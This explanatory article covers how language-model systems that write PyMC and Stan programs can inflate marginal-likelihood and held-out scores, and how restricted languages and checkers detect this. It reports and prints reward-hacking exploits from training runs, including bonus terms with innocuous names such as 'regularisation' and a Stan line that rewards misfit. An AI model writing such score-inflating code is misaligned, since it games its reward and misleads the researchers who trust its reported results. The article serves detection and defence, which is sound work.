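# How AI systems that propose statistical models can inflate the evidence for them, and how to check

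## How AI systems propose statistical models and how the models are scored

A statistical model describes how data arise, precisely enough to give every possible dataset a probability (or, for continuous measurements, a probability density). Scientists use such models to estimate how a disease spreads, how an animal grows or when a neuron fires. Writing a good model takes knowledge of statistics and of the subject, and until recently people did nearly all of this work by hand. Large language models, which power AI chatbots, can now write statistical models as computer code. Other software fits each model to the data and scores it, and the overall system keeps the models that score best.

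The scientist wants a better description of the process that produced the data. A model's score is a stand-in for how well the model describes that process, but the score can rise even when the description has not improved. Evidence inflation is a rise of this kind. Understanding where it comes from requires knowing how the scores work, which an example with three coin flips is enough to show.

### Three coin flips

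Suppose someone flips a coin three times and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The result is 1, 1, 0, one of eight possible records. In the simplest model, the coin is fair and each of the eight records has a probability of 1/8.

A more flexible model treats the coin's bias as unknown and uses θ for the probability that any single flip gives a 1. It needs a prior, which is the set of probabilities the modeller assigns to the possible values of θ before taking the data into account. A uniform prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. For a given θ, the probability of 1, 1, 0 is θ × θ × (1 − θ), which is called the likelihood. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result to total one. The result is the posterior, the probabilities for θ after taking the data into account. With the uniform prior, the posterior density is 12θ²(1 − θ), which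 peaks at 2/3 and has a mean of 3/5. The mean is the fitted model's probability that a fourth flip comes up 1.

A probabilistic program is a statistical model written as code that software can fit to data. In PyMC, a library for the Python language, the coin model takes three lines:

```
with pm.Model():
    theta = pm.Uniform("theta", 0, 1)
    pm.Bernoulli("flips", p=theta, observed=[1, 1, 0])
```

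The second line defines the prior. The third models the recorded flips as depending on θ and adds their log-probability to a running total. PyMC then computes the posterior, usually by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws thousands of values of θ in proportion to their posterior probability. Stan, the other widely used tool, does the same in its own language. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent program as its example of an honest model.

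### Three kinds of score

The marginal likelihood, also called the evidence, is the probability a model gives to the observed data, averaged over its prior:

p(data | model) = ∫ p(data | θ) p(θ) dθ

For the coin with unknown bias, this is the integral of θ²(1 − θ) from 0 to 1, which is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Statisticians usually quote the natural logarithm, about −2.48 here, in units called nats. Each additional nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7. The fair-coin model gives the same record a probability of 1/8, or about −2.08 nats, so the record favors the fair-coin model by 3 to 2.

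The more flexible model can match the data better, but it scores lower because the marginal likelihood averages over every θ the prior allows, including values that fit poorly. With θ set to 2/3, it would give 1, 1, 0 a probability of 4/27, which is higher than the simpler model's 1/8. Averaged over the prior, however, it puts half of its probability on two records that did not occur, with 1/4 on 0, 0, 0 and 1/4 on 1, 1, 1. Each of the other six records, including 1, 1, 0, gets only 1/12.

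*Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (MacKay, 2003) makes a general argument from the fact that each model's probabilities over all possible datasets must sum to one. A complex model can fit more datasets, so it must give each one less probability. When the data are compatible with both models, the simpler one therefore scores higher, even if nobody favoured simplicity beforehand. MacKay's example is the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11, which fits both "add 4 each time" and a cubic formula with fractional coefficients. With plausible ranges for the unknown numbers in each rule, the arithmetic rule gives the sequence a probability of about 0.0001 and the cubic rule about 2.5 × 10⁻¹², a ratio of forty million to one. MacKay calls the penalty the Occam factor, after the principle of preferring simple explanations. In the coin example, multiplying the best fit of 4/27 by the Occam factor of 9/16 gives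 1/12.

The penalty depends on the prior, and most of it disappears if the modeller narrows the prior around the values that fit. MacKay concedes that the exact odds depend on subjective choices about the ranges, though he expects the details to matter less in larger problems.

An information criterion reaches for a similar balance by a shorter road. It takes the fit to the data and subtracts a penalty for the model's flexibility. Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013), in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, explain why some correction is necessary: on average a fitted model predicts new data less accurately than the data used in the fitting, even when the true process is among the candidates. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), on the log scale, is

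log p(data | best-fitting θ) − k

where k is the number of fitted parameters. (Published values usually carry a factor of −2, so that lower is better.) For the coin with unknown bias the fit is log(4/27), or −1.91, and k is 1, so the score is −2.91. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts half of k times the logarithm of the number of data points instead. Despite the different purpose of AIC, BIC is a relative of the marginal likelihood. *The exact form of the 'Ockham factor' in model selection* (2019) splits the log evidence exactly into a fit term minus a "flexibility" term, for any model, and derives the BIC penalty as an approximation to flexibility under certain conditions. Even under those conditions it advises against choosing models by BIC.

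The third kind of score tests predictions directly. A held-out score measures how well a fitted model predicts data that played no part in the fitting. The common version is the held-out log predictive density:

(1/N) Σₙ log [ (1/S) Σₛ p(yₙ | θₛ) ]

The yₙ are N data points set aside in advance, and the θₛ are S draws from the posterior. The inner average is the model's predictive probability for one new point, and the outer average is over the N points. If a fourth flip comes up 1, the coin model with unknown bias scores log(3/5), or −0.51, and the fair coin scores −0.69. If it comes up 0, the fair coin scores higher. When data are scarce, statisticians often use leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out each data point in turn. For the flips 1, 1, 0, the unknown-bias model's three predictive probabilities are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, and their logarithms add up to −2.77.

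| Score for the record 1, 1, 0 (higher is better) | Fair coin | Unknown bias, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| Log marginal likelihood | −2.08 | −2.48 |
| AIC on the log scale | −2.08 | −2.91 |
| Leave-one-out log predictive density | −2.08 | −2.77 |

All three scores favour the fair coin here, which is sensible after only three flips. They can disagree in other cases because they measure different things. The marginal likelihood measures how well the model predicted the data starting from the prior alone. It can be computed flip by flip. The coin model gives the first 1 a probability of 1/2, the second 1 a probability of 2/3 after seeing the first, and the final 0 a probability of 1/4, which again multiply to 1/12. Poor early predictions therefore count in full, even though the model made them before it had learned anything. AIC and held-out scores assess only the fitted model. This difference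 underlies a current dispute about using the marginal likelihood to guess which trained model will do best on new data. Researchers often use it this way, but *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) reports that among trained neural networks, a higher marginal likelihood can go with worse predictions.

### The loop of proposing, fitting, scoring and revising

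All of these scores apply only to models that have already been proposed. MacKay describes data modelling as a cycle in which Bayes' theorem applies at just two steps, fitting each model and comparing the models, and he notes that it provides no method for inventing them. Earlier automated systems avoided this problem by searching a range of models fixed in advance. For the Automatic Statistician, a system from the 2010s, experts defined a small set of building blocks and rules for combining them, and the program searched the combinations.

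*Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (Li, Fox and Goodman, 2024) describes BoxLM, a system in which a language model proposes statistical models. It is named after Box's loop, the cycle of building a model, fitting it, criticising it and trying again. In each round, the language model (a version of GPT-4 that could also read plots) receives the dataset, a description of it, the best programs from the previous round and written advice. It states hypotheses about the data and then writes several PyMC programs. PyMC fits them, and the system scores each one and keeps the best. The system then calls the language model again as a critic, giving it the leading programs, their scores, and the means and variances of the data that the fitted models predict. The critic writes the advice for the next round.

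The method allows either the log marginal likelihood or the leave-one-out log predictive density as the score. Li and colleagues used leave-one-out in the open-ended tests on real datasets. They compared BoxLM's programs with ones that human experts had written for four datasets, each in three versions: the original, a simulated copy, and a simulated copy without labels or a description. BoxLM matched the experts in 9 of the 12 comparisons, but two scores counted as different only if they were more than four standard errors apart.

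One dataset consists of peregrine falcon counts from the French Jura. Given the description, BoxLM proposed logistic growth, a textbook population model that cannot reproduce the initial decline in the counts. It scored −173, against −142 for the expert's model. Without the description, BoxLM proposed a fourth-degree polynomial, which closed most of the gap. The score does not reflect how little use a polynomial is to an ecologist.

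### Averaging and sampling instead of picking a winner

Keeping only the top program discards others that may be nearly as good. *Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) keeps them all. The user describes a problem in plain English, a language model writes many Stan programs for it, and software fits each one separately. The final answer is an average of the posteriors, weighted in proportion to each program's marginal likelihood. The language model's probability of writing each program acts as a prior over models, because more probable programs appear more often in the sample.

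If the two coin models are the candidates, their marginal likelihoods of 1/8 and 1/12 give them weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Their predictions for a fourth flip are 0.5 and 0.6, so the weighted average is 0.54.

Domke generated 1,024 programs for most of his problems. In one of these problems, a user has recorded rain or no rain on 22 days and wants a forecast for the next. Rain fell on 8 of the 22 days, but wet days came in runs and the last three were wet. Of the 960 programs that ran, many treated the days as independent and predicted rain with a probability near 0.36, while others modelled day-to-day persistence and gave about 0.67. The plain average of the predictions was 0.57. The weighted average was 0.79, because one program that modelled dependence over several days received most of the weight.

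That concentration is common in his results. In a polling problem, one program out of 568 got essentially all the weight, and the weighted answer was not clearly better than the plain average. The weights are proportional to probabilities, not to their logarithms, so a program whose score is 10 nats too high gets about 22,000 times the weight it should have. Averaging protects against arbitrary choices among similar models, but not against one inflated score.

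Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, combine the weighting with a loop of revisions. They treat the search as sampling from a posterior over models, in which a model's probability is proportional to its prior probability times its marginal likelihood. Their algorithm, ModelSMC, adapts sequential Monte Carlo, which represents a distribution by a population of weighted samples, or "particles". Each particle is a program. When a few programs hold most of the weight, the algorithm resamples, copying strong programs and dropping weak ones. Each program then either stays unchanged or goes to the language model for revision, together with its recent ancestors and written feedback on how they did. Finally, the algorithm weights every program by its marginal likelihood. The programs are scientific simulators, which produce artificial data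 but give no formula for the probability of real data, so the algorithm must estimate that probability from simulated runs.

Wahl and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their system converges on the correct posterior as the population grows. The proof assumes exact marginal likelihoods and proposals that match the prior, and they acknowledge that the working system has neither. The mismatch between proposals and prior matters more for evidence inflation, because the language model receives feedback on how earlier programs performed on the data. Its new proposals therefore already reflect the data, and weighting them by the same data counts it again as fresh evidence.

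In one test, Wahl and colleagues removed the hormone mechanism from a published simulator of potassium regulation in the kidney, and ModelSMC proposed replacements close in form to the original. The original had been in print since 2022, so it may have been in the language model's training data. In all three benchmark tasks, a stripped-down version with a single particle reached a better median marginal likelihood than the full algorithm, which uses a population of particles. The population does show which alternatives remain plausible. For instance, when asked to extend a classic model of the neuron, the full algorithm consistently put high weight on adding a slow potassium current across repeated runs, but did not settle on which other current should accompany it.

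### Choosing among proposals and training on the score

BoxLM, Large Language Bayes and ModelSMC leave the language model unchanged. They use the score to select or weight programs, and BoxLM and ModelSMC also use it to shape the next prompt. The same is true of AutoStan (Dürr, 2026), in which a coding agent keeps or reverts each edit according to a held-out score.

Reinforcement learning also adjusts the language model's internal parameters so that high-scoring output becomes more likely. Karwowski and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, this way on the three-flip problem. At each training step, the model received five prompts and wrote 160 programs for each. Each prompt contained a new record of three flips from a coin whose bias was drawn from a uniform distribution. The reward was the log marginal likelihood that each program reported for its record. The training algorithm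 made programs more likely if they scored above the average for their prompt and less likely otherwise. By the fifth step, some programs showed likelihood hacking, meaning that the probabilities they reported for the eight possible records did not add up to one.

Training differs from the other systems partly in degree. A loop that shows the language model its best programs and asks for better ones also favours whatever raises the score. The term "fit-based reward" covers both cases. It means any of the three scores when someone trains an AI system, or tells it, to maximize that score. But training makes every fault that raises the score more frequent in the next batch, whereas a system that only selects programs gets faulty ones by accident.

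### Three routes to an inflated score

A program can report the wrong score. For example, adding log 12 to the coin model's running total raises the reported probability of 1, 1, 0 from its correct value of 1/12 to 1, and the score from −2.48 to 0, without changing what the model implies about the coin. The program's total mass, which is the sum of the reported probabilities over all eight records, is then 12 instead of 1. Such errors can also occur without an exploit, and they can make the score too low. Domke notes that Stan does not rescale certain truncated distributions, so the score of a model with a half-normal prior can be 0.69 nats too low.

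A model whose probabilities are reported correctly can also score well because it was written to fit the data. Someone who has seen 1, 1, 0 can propose a coin with θ fixed at 2/3, which scores −1.91 and beats the fair coin. A model that gives the record 1, 1, 0 a probability of 1 and everything else 0 gets a perfect score of 0. Both models have a total mass of exactly one. Milder versions of this look like ordinary practice. When BoxLM modelled the growth of 27 dugongs (sea cows), it set the prior for their full-grown length from the lengths in the dataset. The marginal likelihood penalises a vague prior, and a prior taken from the data avoids that penalty. Leave-one-out scores only partly protect against this, because the length of each animal left out had already been used to set the prior.

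The remaining way to inflate the evidence is to select the best of many tries, which can happen without a faulty program or a look at the data. Suppose eight models are written before a coin is flipped three times, and each is certain of a different record. One of them must score a perfect 0. If the coin is in fact fair, that winner has a one-in-eight chance of predicting the next three flips correctly. Selection bias is the amount by which the best score among many candidates overstates that candidate's true quality. A full Bayesian calculation would correct for it in this case. Someone who had split their belief evenly between the fair coin and the group of eight would find the fair coin and the winner equally probable afterwards, because the winner started with only an eighth of the group's share. The evidence is inflated when the winner's score is reported without the other seven. Language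 models can quickly lengthen the list of unreported tries. Domke's system wrote 1,024 candidate models for a problem in 10 to 15 minutes on a single graphics processor.

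## Programs that report scores which are not probabilities

One extra line can raise the score of the coin program by any amount its author chooses:

```
with pm.Model():
    theta = pm.Uniform("theta", 0, 1)
    pm.Bernoulli("flips", p=theta, observed=[1, 1, 0])
    pm.Potential("bonus", pm.math.log(10000.0))
```

The last line adds log 10,000, or 9.21 nats, to the program's score, raising it from −2.48 to about 6.73. That corresponds to a reported probability of 833 for the record 1, 1, 0. No probability can exceed one, but PyMC runs the program without an error. Karwowski and colleagues named and defined likelihood hacking, and their experiments provide nearly all the direct evidence on how often language models do it.

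### How a program adds up its score

Suppose the software tries θ = 0.6 in the original coin program. The prior line adds 0 to the total, because the uniform density between 0 and 1 is 1, and log 1 = 0. The line for the flips adds log 0.6 + log 0.6 + log 0.4, or −1.94. The software does the same for many other values of θ, converts the totals back from logarithms and integrates over θ, which gives the marginal likelihood of 1/12.

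`pm.Potential` adds any term the modeller supplies to the same total. The term can be a constant or a formula involving θ, and it need not come from a probability distribution. Stan's equivalent is `target +=`, and Karwowski and colleagues list similar constructs in NumPyro, Pyro, WebPPL and Turing. In BUGS and JAGS, two older tools, modellers get the same effect by inventing a data point whose probability equals the term they want to add.

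Statisticians have good uses for these constructs, such as writing distributions that the language lacks, adding expert knowledge, and, in Stan, mixing several distributions, for which it has no built-in operator. A stray constant also doesn't change the posterior, which is what the software is usually used to compute. MCMC compares the totals at two values of θ to determine whether to move from one to the other, so a constant added to both cancels. With the 9.21-nat bonus, the posterior for the coin is still 12θ²(1 − θ). MCMC does not use the marginal likelihood, so an analyst who only wants the posterior may never notice that the marginal likelihood is wrong by a factor of 10,000.

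### The total-mass condition

The fault shows up only when one also considers the records that did not occur. Write Z(y) for the marginal likelihood that a program would report if the data were y. For a statistical model, these values add up to one. Karwowski and colleagues define likelihood hacking as a failure of that condition:

Σ Z(y) ≠ 1, summing over every possible dataset y

The sum, or the integral for continuous data, is the total mass, M. The original coin program has M = 1. The bonus multiplies the reported probabilities of all eight records by 10,000, so M becomes 10,000.

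The definition of likelihood hacking concerns only the program's arithmetic, so it includes innocent mistakes and programs whose total mass is below one. Some programs take inputs that they do not model, such as the doses in a drug trial. These programs meet the definition if their total mass differs from one for even a single setting of the inputs, because a language model trained on the score could learn to steer towards that setting. A program whose total mass is one may still describe the data badly.

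What the condition does is make the score mean something. Dividing Z(y) by M gives a proper distribution, q(y), so any program's score splits into two parts:

log Z(y) = log q(y) + log M

The average of log q(y) over new data from the true process is highest when q matches that process. Any other q falls short of that maximum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. When M is one, log M is zero, and Karwowski and colleagues show that raising the average score is then the same as reducing the divergence. This equivalence fails if M can vary. On the record 1, 1, 0, a perfect forecast would beat the original coin program by only 2.48 nats, but log M has no upper limit.

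Held-out scores also require a proper probability distribution. Dürr notes that the true predictive distribution gets the best possible average held-out score, which is a reason to trust such scores. In AutoStan, the agent never sees the test data and cannot read the script that evaluates its models. But the script computes the score from `log_lik`, a list of log-probabilities that the agent's own Stan program must output, so hiding the test data does not ensure that these numbers come from a proper distribution.

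### Ways to break the condition

**Bonus terms.** A bonus that varies with θ changes the posterior as well as the score. One example is −log θ − log(1 − θ). Three programs in the training runs of Karwowski and colleagues contained this bonus, with a millionth added inside each logarithm to avoid infinities. Without the millionth, the bonus cancels one factor of θ and the factor of 1 − θ in the coin program's likelihood for 1, 1, 0. This leaves θ, which integrates to 1/2 from 0 to 1, so the reported probability is 1/2 and the score is −0.69. For 1, 1, 1 the integral is infinite. The model is equivalent to a familiar one with a flat prior on the log-odds of heads, from minus infinity to plus infinity. Stan uses a flat prior by default for any unbounded parameter without a stated prior. This is a common convenience when the posterior is the goal, but the prior's total mass is infinite.

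**Observing the same data twice.** If the line for the flips appears twice, the likelihood becomes θ⁴(1 − θ)², whose integral is 4! × 2!/7!, or 1/105. The score falls to −4.65 because squaring a number below one makes it smaller. The records 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1 get 1/7 each and the other six get 1/105 each, so the total mass is 12/35, which breaks the rule that it must be 1. Counting the three flips as six also shrinks the posterior standard deviation of θ from 0.20 to 0.16.

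With continuous data, the same trick can raise a program's score, because a probability density can exceed one. Suppose a model describes an animal's length as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The density at the centre is about 4 per metre, so a measurement there scores 1.38 nats, and observing it twice scores 2.77. If the lengths are in centimetres, the density at the centre is only 0.04 and the log-density is −3.22, so observing the measurement twice scores −6.44. Changing the units shifts the scores of all proper models by the same amount, which preserves their ranking, but shifts the double-counting program's score by twice that amount. The program can therefore score higher than a proper model in metres and lower than the same model in centimetres.

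**Adding densities instead of mixing them.** A mixture is a weighted average of distributions, with weights that add up to one. Leaving out the weights inflates the result. If a program adds each flip's probability to itself, the probabilities of the two outcomes total 2 instead of 1, and those of the eight possible records of three flips total 8. The program then reports 8/12 for the record 1, 1, 0 instead of 1/12. The log of 8/12 is −0.41 nats, which is below zero and so looks like a valid log probability.

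**Letting parameters depend on the observation.** A program can set θ to the average of the flips it receives. For 1, 1, 0 it scores −1.91, the same as a coin with θ fixed at 2/3. But the program changes θ for each record, so its total mass over the eight possible records is 26/9 instead of 1. One program from the training runs calculated the probability of each flip from the log-odds of the flip itself, which are plus infinity for a 1 and minus infinity for a 0, so it assigned probability 1 to any record it received.

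| Coin program | Reported probability of 1, 1, 0 | Score | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown bias, uniform prior | 1/12 | −2.48 | 1 |
| Constant bonus of 9.21 nats | 833 | 6.73 | 10,000 |
| Bonus of −log θ − log(1 − θ) | 1/2 | −0.69 | infinite |
| Flips observed twice | 1/105 | −4.65 | 12/35 |
| Each flip's probability added to itself | 2/3 | −0.41 | 8 |
| θ set to the average of the flips | 4/27 | −1.91 | 26/9 |
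| Each flip's probability set by that flip | 1 | 0 | 8 |

### How often untrained models write such programs

Language models write these constructs even when nobody trains them on the score, probably because they are common in human code. Domke told Llama-3.3-70B, the model that wrote the Stan programs for Large Language Bayes, never to use `target +=`. The construct remained common, and Domke discarded every program that contained it. Other faults, such as flat priors or two distributions assigned to the same variable, are harder to detect automatically, so Domke inspected the programs that received high weight and found only a handful of cases.

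To measure a base rate, Karwowski and colleagues collected 200 PyMC programs from each of seven language models that had not been trained on the task, and ran a rule-based classifier over them. It flagged 11 of the 1,400 programs, or 0.79%. Mistral 7B had the highest rate, at 2%, though only 6% of its programs compiled. Qwen3 Coder 480B, the largest of the seven, had no flagged programs, but a sample of 200 could easily miss a true rate of 1%. The sample did not include Qwen3-4B, the model they later trained.

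### Training on coin flips

The training experiment had two runs, of 29 and 28 steps, with about 800 programs at each step. Python code that failed to run did not influence the training, and the researchers capped the reward at 20 nats. The model's instructions listed `pm.Potential` and a command for defining custom densities among the constructs it could use.

Training favours programs that score above the average for their prompt, which gives exploits a large advantage. If 159 of the 160 programs for a prompt average −2.5 and the other reaches the cap, it scores about 22 nats above the group's average. By comparison, the fair-coin program and the unknown-bias program differ by only 0.4 nats on the record 1, 1, 0.

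Karwowski and colleagues tested for likelihood hacking directly by running each program on all eight possible records, estimating the marginal likelihood each time and adding up the results to get the total mass. They flagged a program if the logarithm of the total mass was more than 0.05 away from zero, which means a total below about 0.95 or above about 1.05. This tolerance allows for error in the estimates, so the check can miss small violations. The number of runs doubles with every additional flip, so the 22 days of rain data in Domke's forecasting problem would require more than four million runs for a single program.

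Every five steps, the researchers ran this test on 5 to 10 programs from the current batch. By step 5, each run had produced one non-normalised program among the eight checked. A proper program cannot receive a reward above zero on this task, but 64 programs in one run and 42 in the other did, with outliers between 7 and 20 nats. All programs above 3 nats contained a bonus term. One of them also observed the flips twice, but the second observation used a uniform density and added nothing to the score.

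The bonus terms often had innocuous names, such as "smoothness" and "bias_prior", so a reader skimming the code could miss the problem. One program used the name "regularisation", which normally means a penalty on extreme parameter values, for the term −10 log(|p − 0.5| + 10⁻⁶), where p is the probability of heads. This term adds at least 6.9 nats whatever p is, and 138 nats when p is exactly one half. Such names need not indicate an intention to deceive, since a language model trained on a lot of statistical code will tend to give an added term a conventional name.

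A program can add a bonus to its score and still score below zero. One program added ln(n + 1), where n is the number of flips. With three flips, the bonus was 1.39 nats and the total score was −0.51, which looked like the score of any good model. Counting positive scores therefore understates how often programs gained from a bonus.

There is solid evidence that such programs appear early, but training may have had little to do with it. The catalogue of exploits includes one from step 0, with a reward of 7.62 nats, and several from steps 1 and 2, when the model had received almost no training. At the base rate of 0.79%, a batch of 800 programs would contain about six flagged ones anyway, and their high rewards would make them stand out.

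It is less clear that training made likelihood hacking more common. In the abstract of the conference version of their paper, Karwowski and colleagues write that training drove violation rates "well above the untrained-model baseline". They compare 0.79%, the share of all outputs that a classifier flagged as exploits, with the share of valid programs that contained `pm.Potential`, which was 4.6% in one run and 3.6% in the other. These measures are not comparable, because the second counts every use of a construct that the instructions had offered, whatever its effect on the score. The enumeration test gives a lower rate, flagging 11 of 961 sampled programs (1.1%) across six unfiltered coin-flip runs. Runs this short show at most that the reward strongly favours likelihood hacking and that the model kept producing it at a low rate.

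### Regression in Stan

Karwowski and colleagues also tried regression with continuous data. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote PyMC programs for a task with three predictors. By step 11 it had written one with an ordinary linear model, a half-Cauchy prior on the noise level σ, and a bonus of log σ − 1. The accompanying comment described the bonus as an optional prior that would make the model easier to estimate. The bonus multiplies the reported probability by σ/e, so the total mass is the prior mean of σ divided by e. A half-Cauchy distribution has an infinite mean, so the total mass is infinite. Even a careful reviewer might miss this without doing the calculation.

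In a longer experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote Stan programs relating one predictor to one response. Each program received eight data points to fit, and the reward was its score on eight held-out points, based on how much each new point raised the log marginal likelihood. The researchers measured the total mass by integrating numerically over possible values of the new point.

The held-out data gave no protection. At one stage of the training, a program earned a reward of 1841.57, against an average of −2.86. Its model block calculated the distance between each response and the regression line, squared it and added the squares to the score:

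```
residual = y - beta * X;
target += sum(residual.^2);
```

A normal distribution with a standard deviation of one subtracts half of each squared distance. This program does the opposite, so it gives higher scores to slopes that miss the data by more. Its score would be infinite for any dataset if the software integrated over all possible slopes, and is finite only because the software used a limited range. Two earlier batches also contained programs with the same idea.

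Training nevertheless did not converge on such programs. Over 200 steps, the share of prompt groups with at least one likelihood-hacking program drifted upward, but the 95% confidence interval for the trend included zero. The average reward levelled off. The model's output lost nearly all its variety, until only about 5% of the programs in a batch were distinct, and most programs were correct and had modest scores. Karwowski and colleagues see this loss of variety as the main obstacle to learning likelihood hacking. For lack of time, they did not try the usual remedies, such as a reward for varied output. This training procedure did not teach the model likelihood hacking, but the run does not show that the behaviour is hard to learn.

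The prompts complicate matters further, because one of the eight sets of instructions recommended "unnormalized log density terms" as a high-scoring pattern and gave an example that counted the responses twice. The example would lower a program's score, since the density it adds never exceeds 0.8, and the researchers say they kept high-scoring exploits out of the prompts. But a model that reads such advice has less to discover. A later program repeated the example almost word for word and multiplied the second term by the slope, which turns that term's penalty for a poor fit into a bonus when the slope is negative.

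### Larger models

Both trained models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family and are tiny by the standards of late 2026. No one appears to have published a replication, or a test of likelihood hacking with a leading model. Likelihood hacking is a form of reward hacking, which is any behaviour that earns a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Research on reward hacking gives reason to expect results to differ between models.

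How readily a model learns to reward hack may depend on its model family. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, in which reinforcement learning produced less reward hacking than the researchers expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalise reward hacking from one coding problem to another. When they instead fine-tuned models on examples, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models generalised it much more readily. If the same holds for statistical code, experiments on Qwen models may understate the problem.

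More capable models could inflate scores either more or less than weaker ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Method (2026)* examines language models that use shortcuts to answer hard science questions. Weaker models took shortcuts more often when they could not solve a problem properly, with a correlation of −0.86 between accuracy and the tendency to do so. Stronger models' shortcuts were more likely to produce answers that the benchmark counted as correct. By analogy, a stronger model might need a bonus term less often, since it can write a good statistical model instead, but it might also be better at using one to raise its score. The analogy is speculative, because a science question has a fixed right answer, whereas a fit-based reward can always go higher.

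In the closest work with a recent model, *Agentic Distributional Regression* (Tedesco and Finazzi, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs that predict the full distribution of a response from a set of inputs. The criterion was again the log score on new data, and the agents had the best average performance of the methods compared. The design avoids the problem because each program returns a distribution from a fixed library instead of reporting a score. The library rescales the weights of any mixture to total one and calculates the density itself, so the programs had no running total to inflate. The experiment therefore cannot show whether Opus 5.5 would have inflated one.

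## Checking that a program defines a proper probability model

Summing the probabilities a program reports for every possible record gives its total mass, but the work doubles with each extra flip. Karwowski and colleagues propose restricting the programming language instead, so that every program it accepts has a total mass of one. A checker then only has to examine the code, so the amount of work doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

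### Three restrictions

Their proof concerns a small language in which a program can do three things that matter here. It can sample an unknown quantity from a distribution. It can observe a value under a distribution, which adds the log-probability of that value to the score. In the unrestricted version it can also add any number it likes to the score. The safe version has these rules:

- The program observes each data point exactly once, does not use it for anything else before then, and observes nothing except data.
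- It cannot add free terms to the score.
- Every distribution is proper, meaning that its probabilities total one. A program may mix two distributions with weights that add up to one, but may not simply add their densities.

The program may observe only the data because other observations can inflate the evidence. For example, a program that observes the number 0 under a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.001 adds 5.99 nats to its log evidence, even though that 0 is not part of the data.

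Once the program has observed a data point, it can use that point freely. For example, a rain model can observe Monday's weather and then use it to predict Tuesday's. A program can also use a sampled quantity to choose between two branches, provided both observe the same data.

### Why the total is always one

The theorem is that, for every program in the safe language, the reported probabilities of the possible datasets add up to one (or integrate to one, for continuous data). This holds for all values of any inputs that the program does not model, such as drug doses.

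The coin program with unknown bias is an example. For a given θ, it multiplies three factors, one for each flip. The third factor is θ if the flip is 1 and 1 − θ if it is 0. These two values add up to one whatever θ and the first two flips are, so summing over the third flip removes its factor. Summing over the second flip and then the first removes their factors in the same way, which leaves only the prior for θ, and the prior integrates to one. The argument still works if the probability of each flip depends on the flips before it, because each sum holds the earlier flips fixed.

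The exploits fail this check. If a program observes a flip twice, the factor for that flip is θ² or (1 − θ)², and the two add up to 1/2 instead of 1 when θ is 1/2. If a program reads a flip and sets θ equal to it, the factor is 1 for either result, so the sum is 2. A free term isn't tied to any data point, so summing over the data never removes it.

The full proof is by induction on the structure of the program. It starts with single operations, then shows that the total stays at one when a program runs one safe piece after another or chooses between two. The sequential case requires swapping the order of two integrals, one over unknown quantities and one over data, which is allowed because the integrand is never negative.

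### What maximising the score then means

With a total mass of one, a program can raise its average score on new data only by reducing its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true process, and the theorem secures that condition. If h(y) is the true probability of a dataset y and q(y) the probability that a program gives it, the divergence is

KL(h‖q) = Σ h(y) log [ h(y) / q(y) ]

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

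Suppose the coin is fair, and the model fitted to 1, 1, 0 gives a probability of 3/5 that the next flip is a 1. The model's average score on that flip is −0.714, while the true probabilities would average −0.693. The gap of about 0.02 is the divergence. In ordinary PyMC, a bonus of 0.03 nats would more than close this gap without changing the prediction, whereas in the safe language the only way to close it is to move the prediction from 3/5 towards 1/2.

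This holds for the average over new data, not for data the language model has already seen. The prompts in the coin experiment contained the three flips, so a program could copy them in, assign probability 1 to the sequence 1, 1, 0, and get a perfect score of 0 while still following the rules. The theorem guarantees that the score is the logarithm of a real probability, but a bad model can also meet that condition.

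### Checkers for PyMC and Stan

Karwowski and colleagues built two checkers that approximate the safe language in practice, and also tried an AI judge.

SafePyMC inspects the model that a PyMC program has built, before any fitting. It rejects the model if it contains a `pm.Potential` term or an unrestricted custom density, or if its observations are not tied to the supplied data. In a test, it rejected all 20 high-reward exploits and accepted the one honest model, a coin with unknown bias. The test was easy because the researchers picked the exploits from the programs with the highest rewards, which relied on `pm.Potential`. A text search for that name would probably have done as well. One honest model is also too few to estimate how often SafePyMC raises false alarms.

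They later ran SafePyMC on 37,339 valid programs from their training experiments, and it rejected all 116 that had received a positive reward. A numerical audit of 108 of these found evidence of likelihood hacking in 86 and was inconclusive for the other 22. The audit did not establish how often SafePyMC rejects proper models.

SafeStan applies stricter rules to Stan code. In Stan, the line `flips ~ bernoulli(theta)` observes the flips. The user names the data that the model is supposed to explain, and each named variable must appear exactly once on the left of a `~`, before any other use. Each parameter needs exactly one prior, so a program can't rely on Stan's default flat priors. Only built-in distributions may follow the `~`. SafeStan also bans `target +=`, observations inside loops, and several commands that could alter the score or cut it off. These rules don't cover Stan's default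 setting of dropping constant terms from the score, which doesn't affect the posterior but distorts the marginal likelihood. Karwowski and colleagues switched this setting off in their regression experiment.

For the coin-flip training, software translated each PyMC program into Stan so that a gate based on SafeStan's rules could check it. The 12-step run produced 4,800 programs. The system discarded about 250 of them (5.2%) because the software could not translate them. The gate flagged only eight (about 0.17%). Pattern matching caught seven of these, and the SafeStan compiler caught the other, which branched on the data.

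The judge was GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025. It labelled each program as honest or likelihood-hacking, and flagged programs received a penalty of −100. In a separate 12-step run of 9,600 programs, it flagged five. One of these contained a bonus just under the 0.05-nat tolerance of the enumeration test over all eight records. Reading the code can therefore catch bonuses that the enumeration test misses, although a bonus that small makes very little difference.

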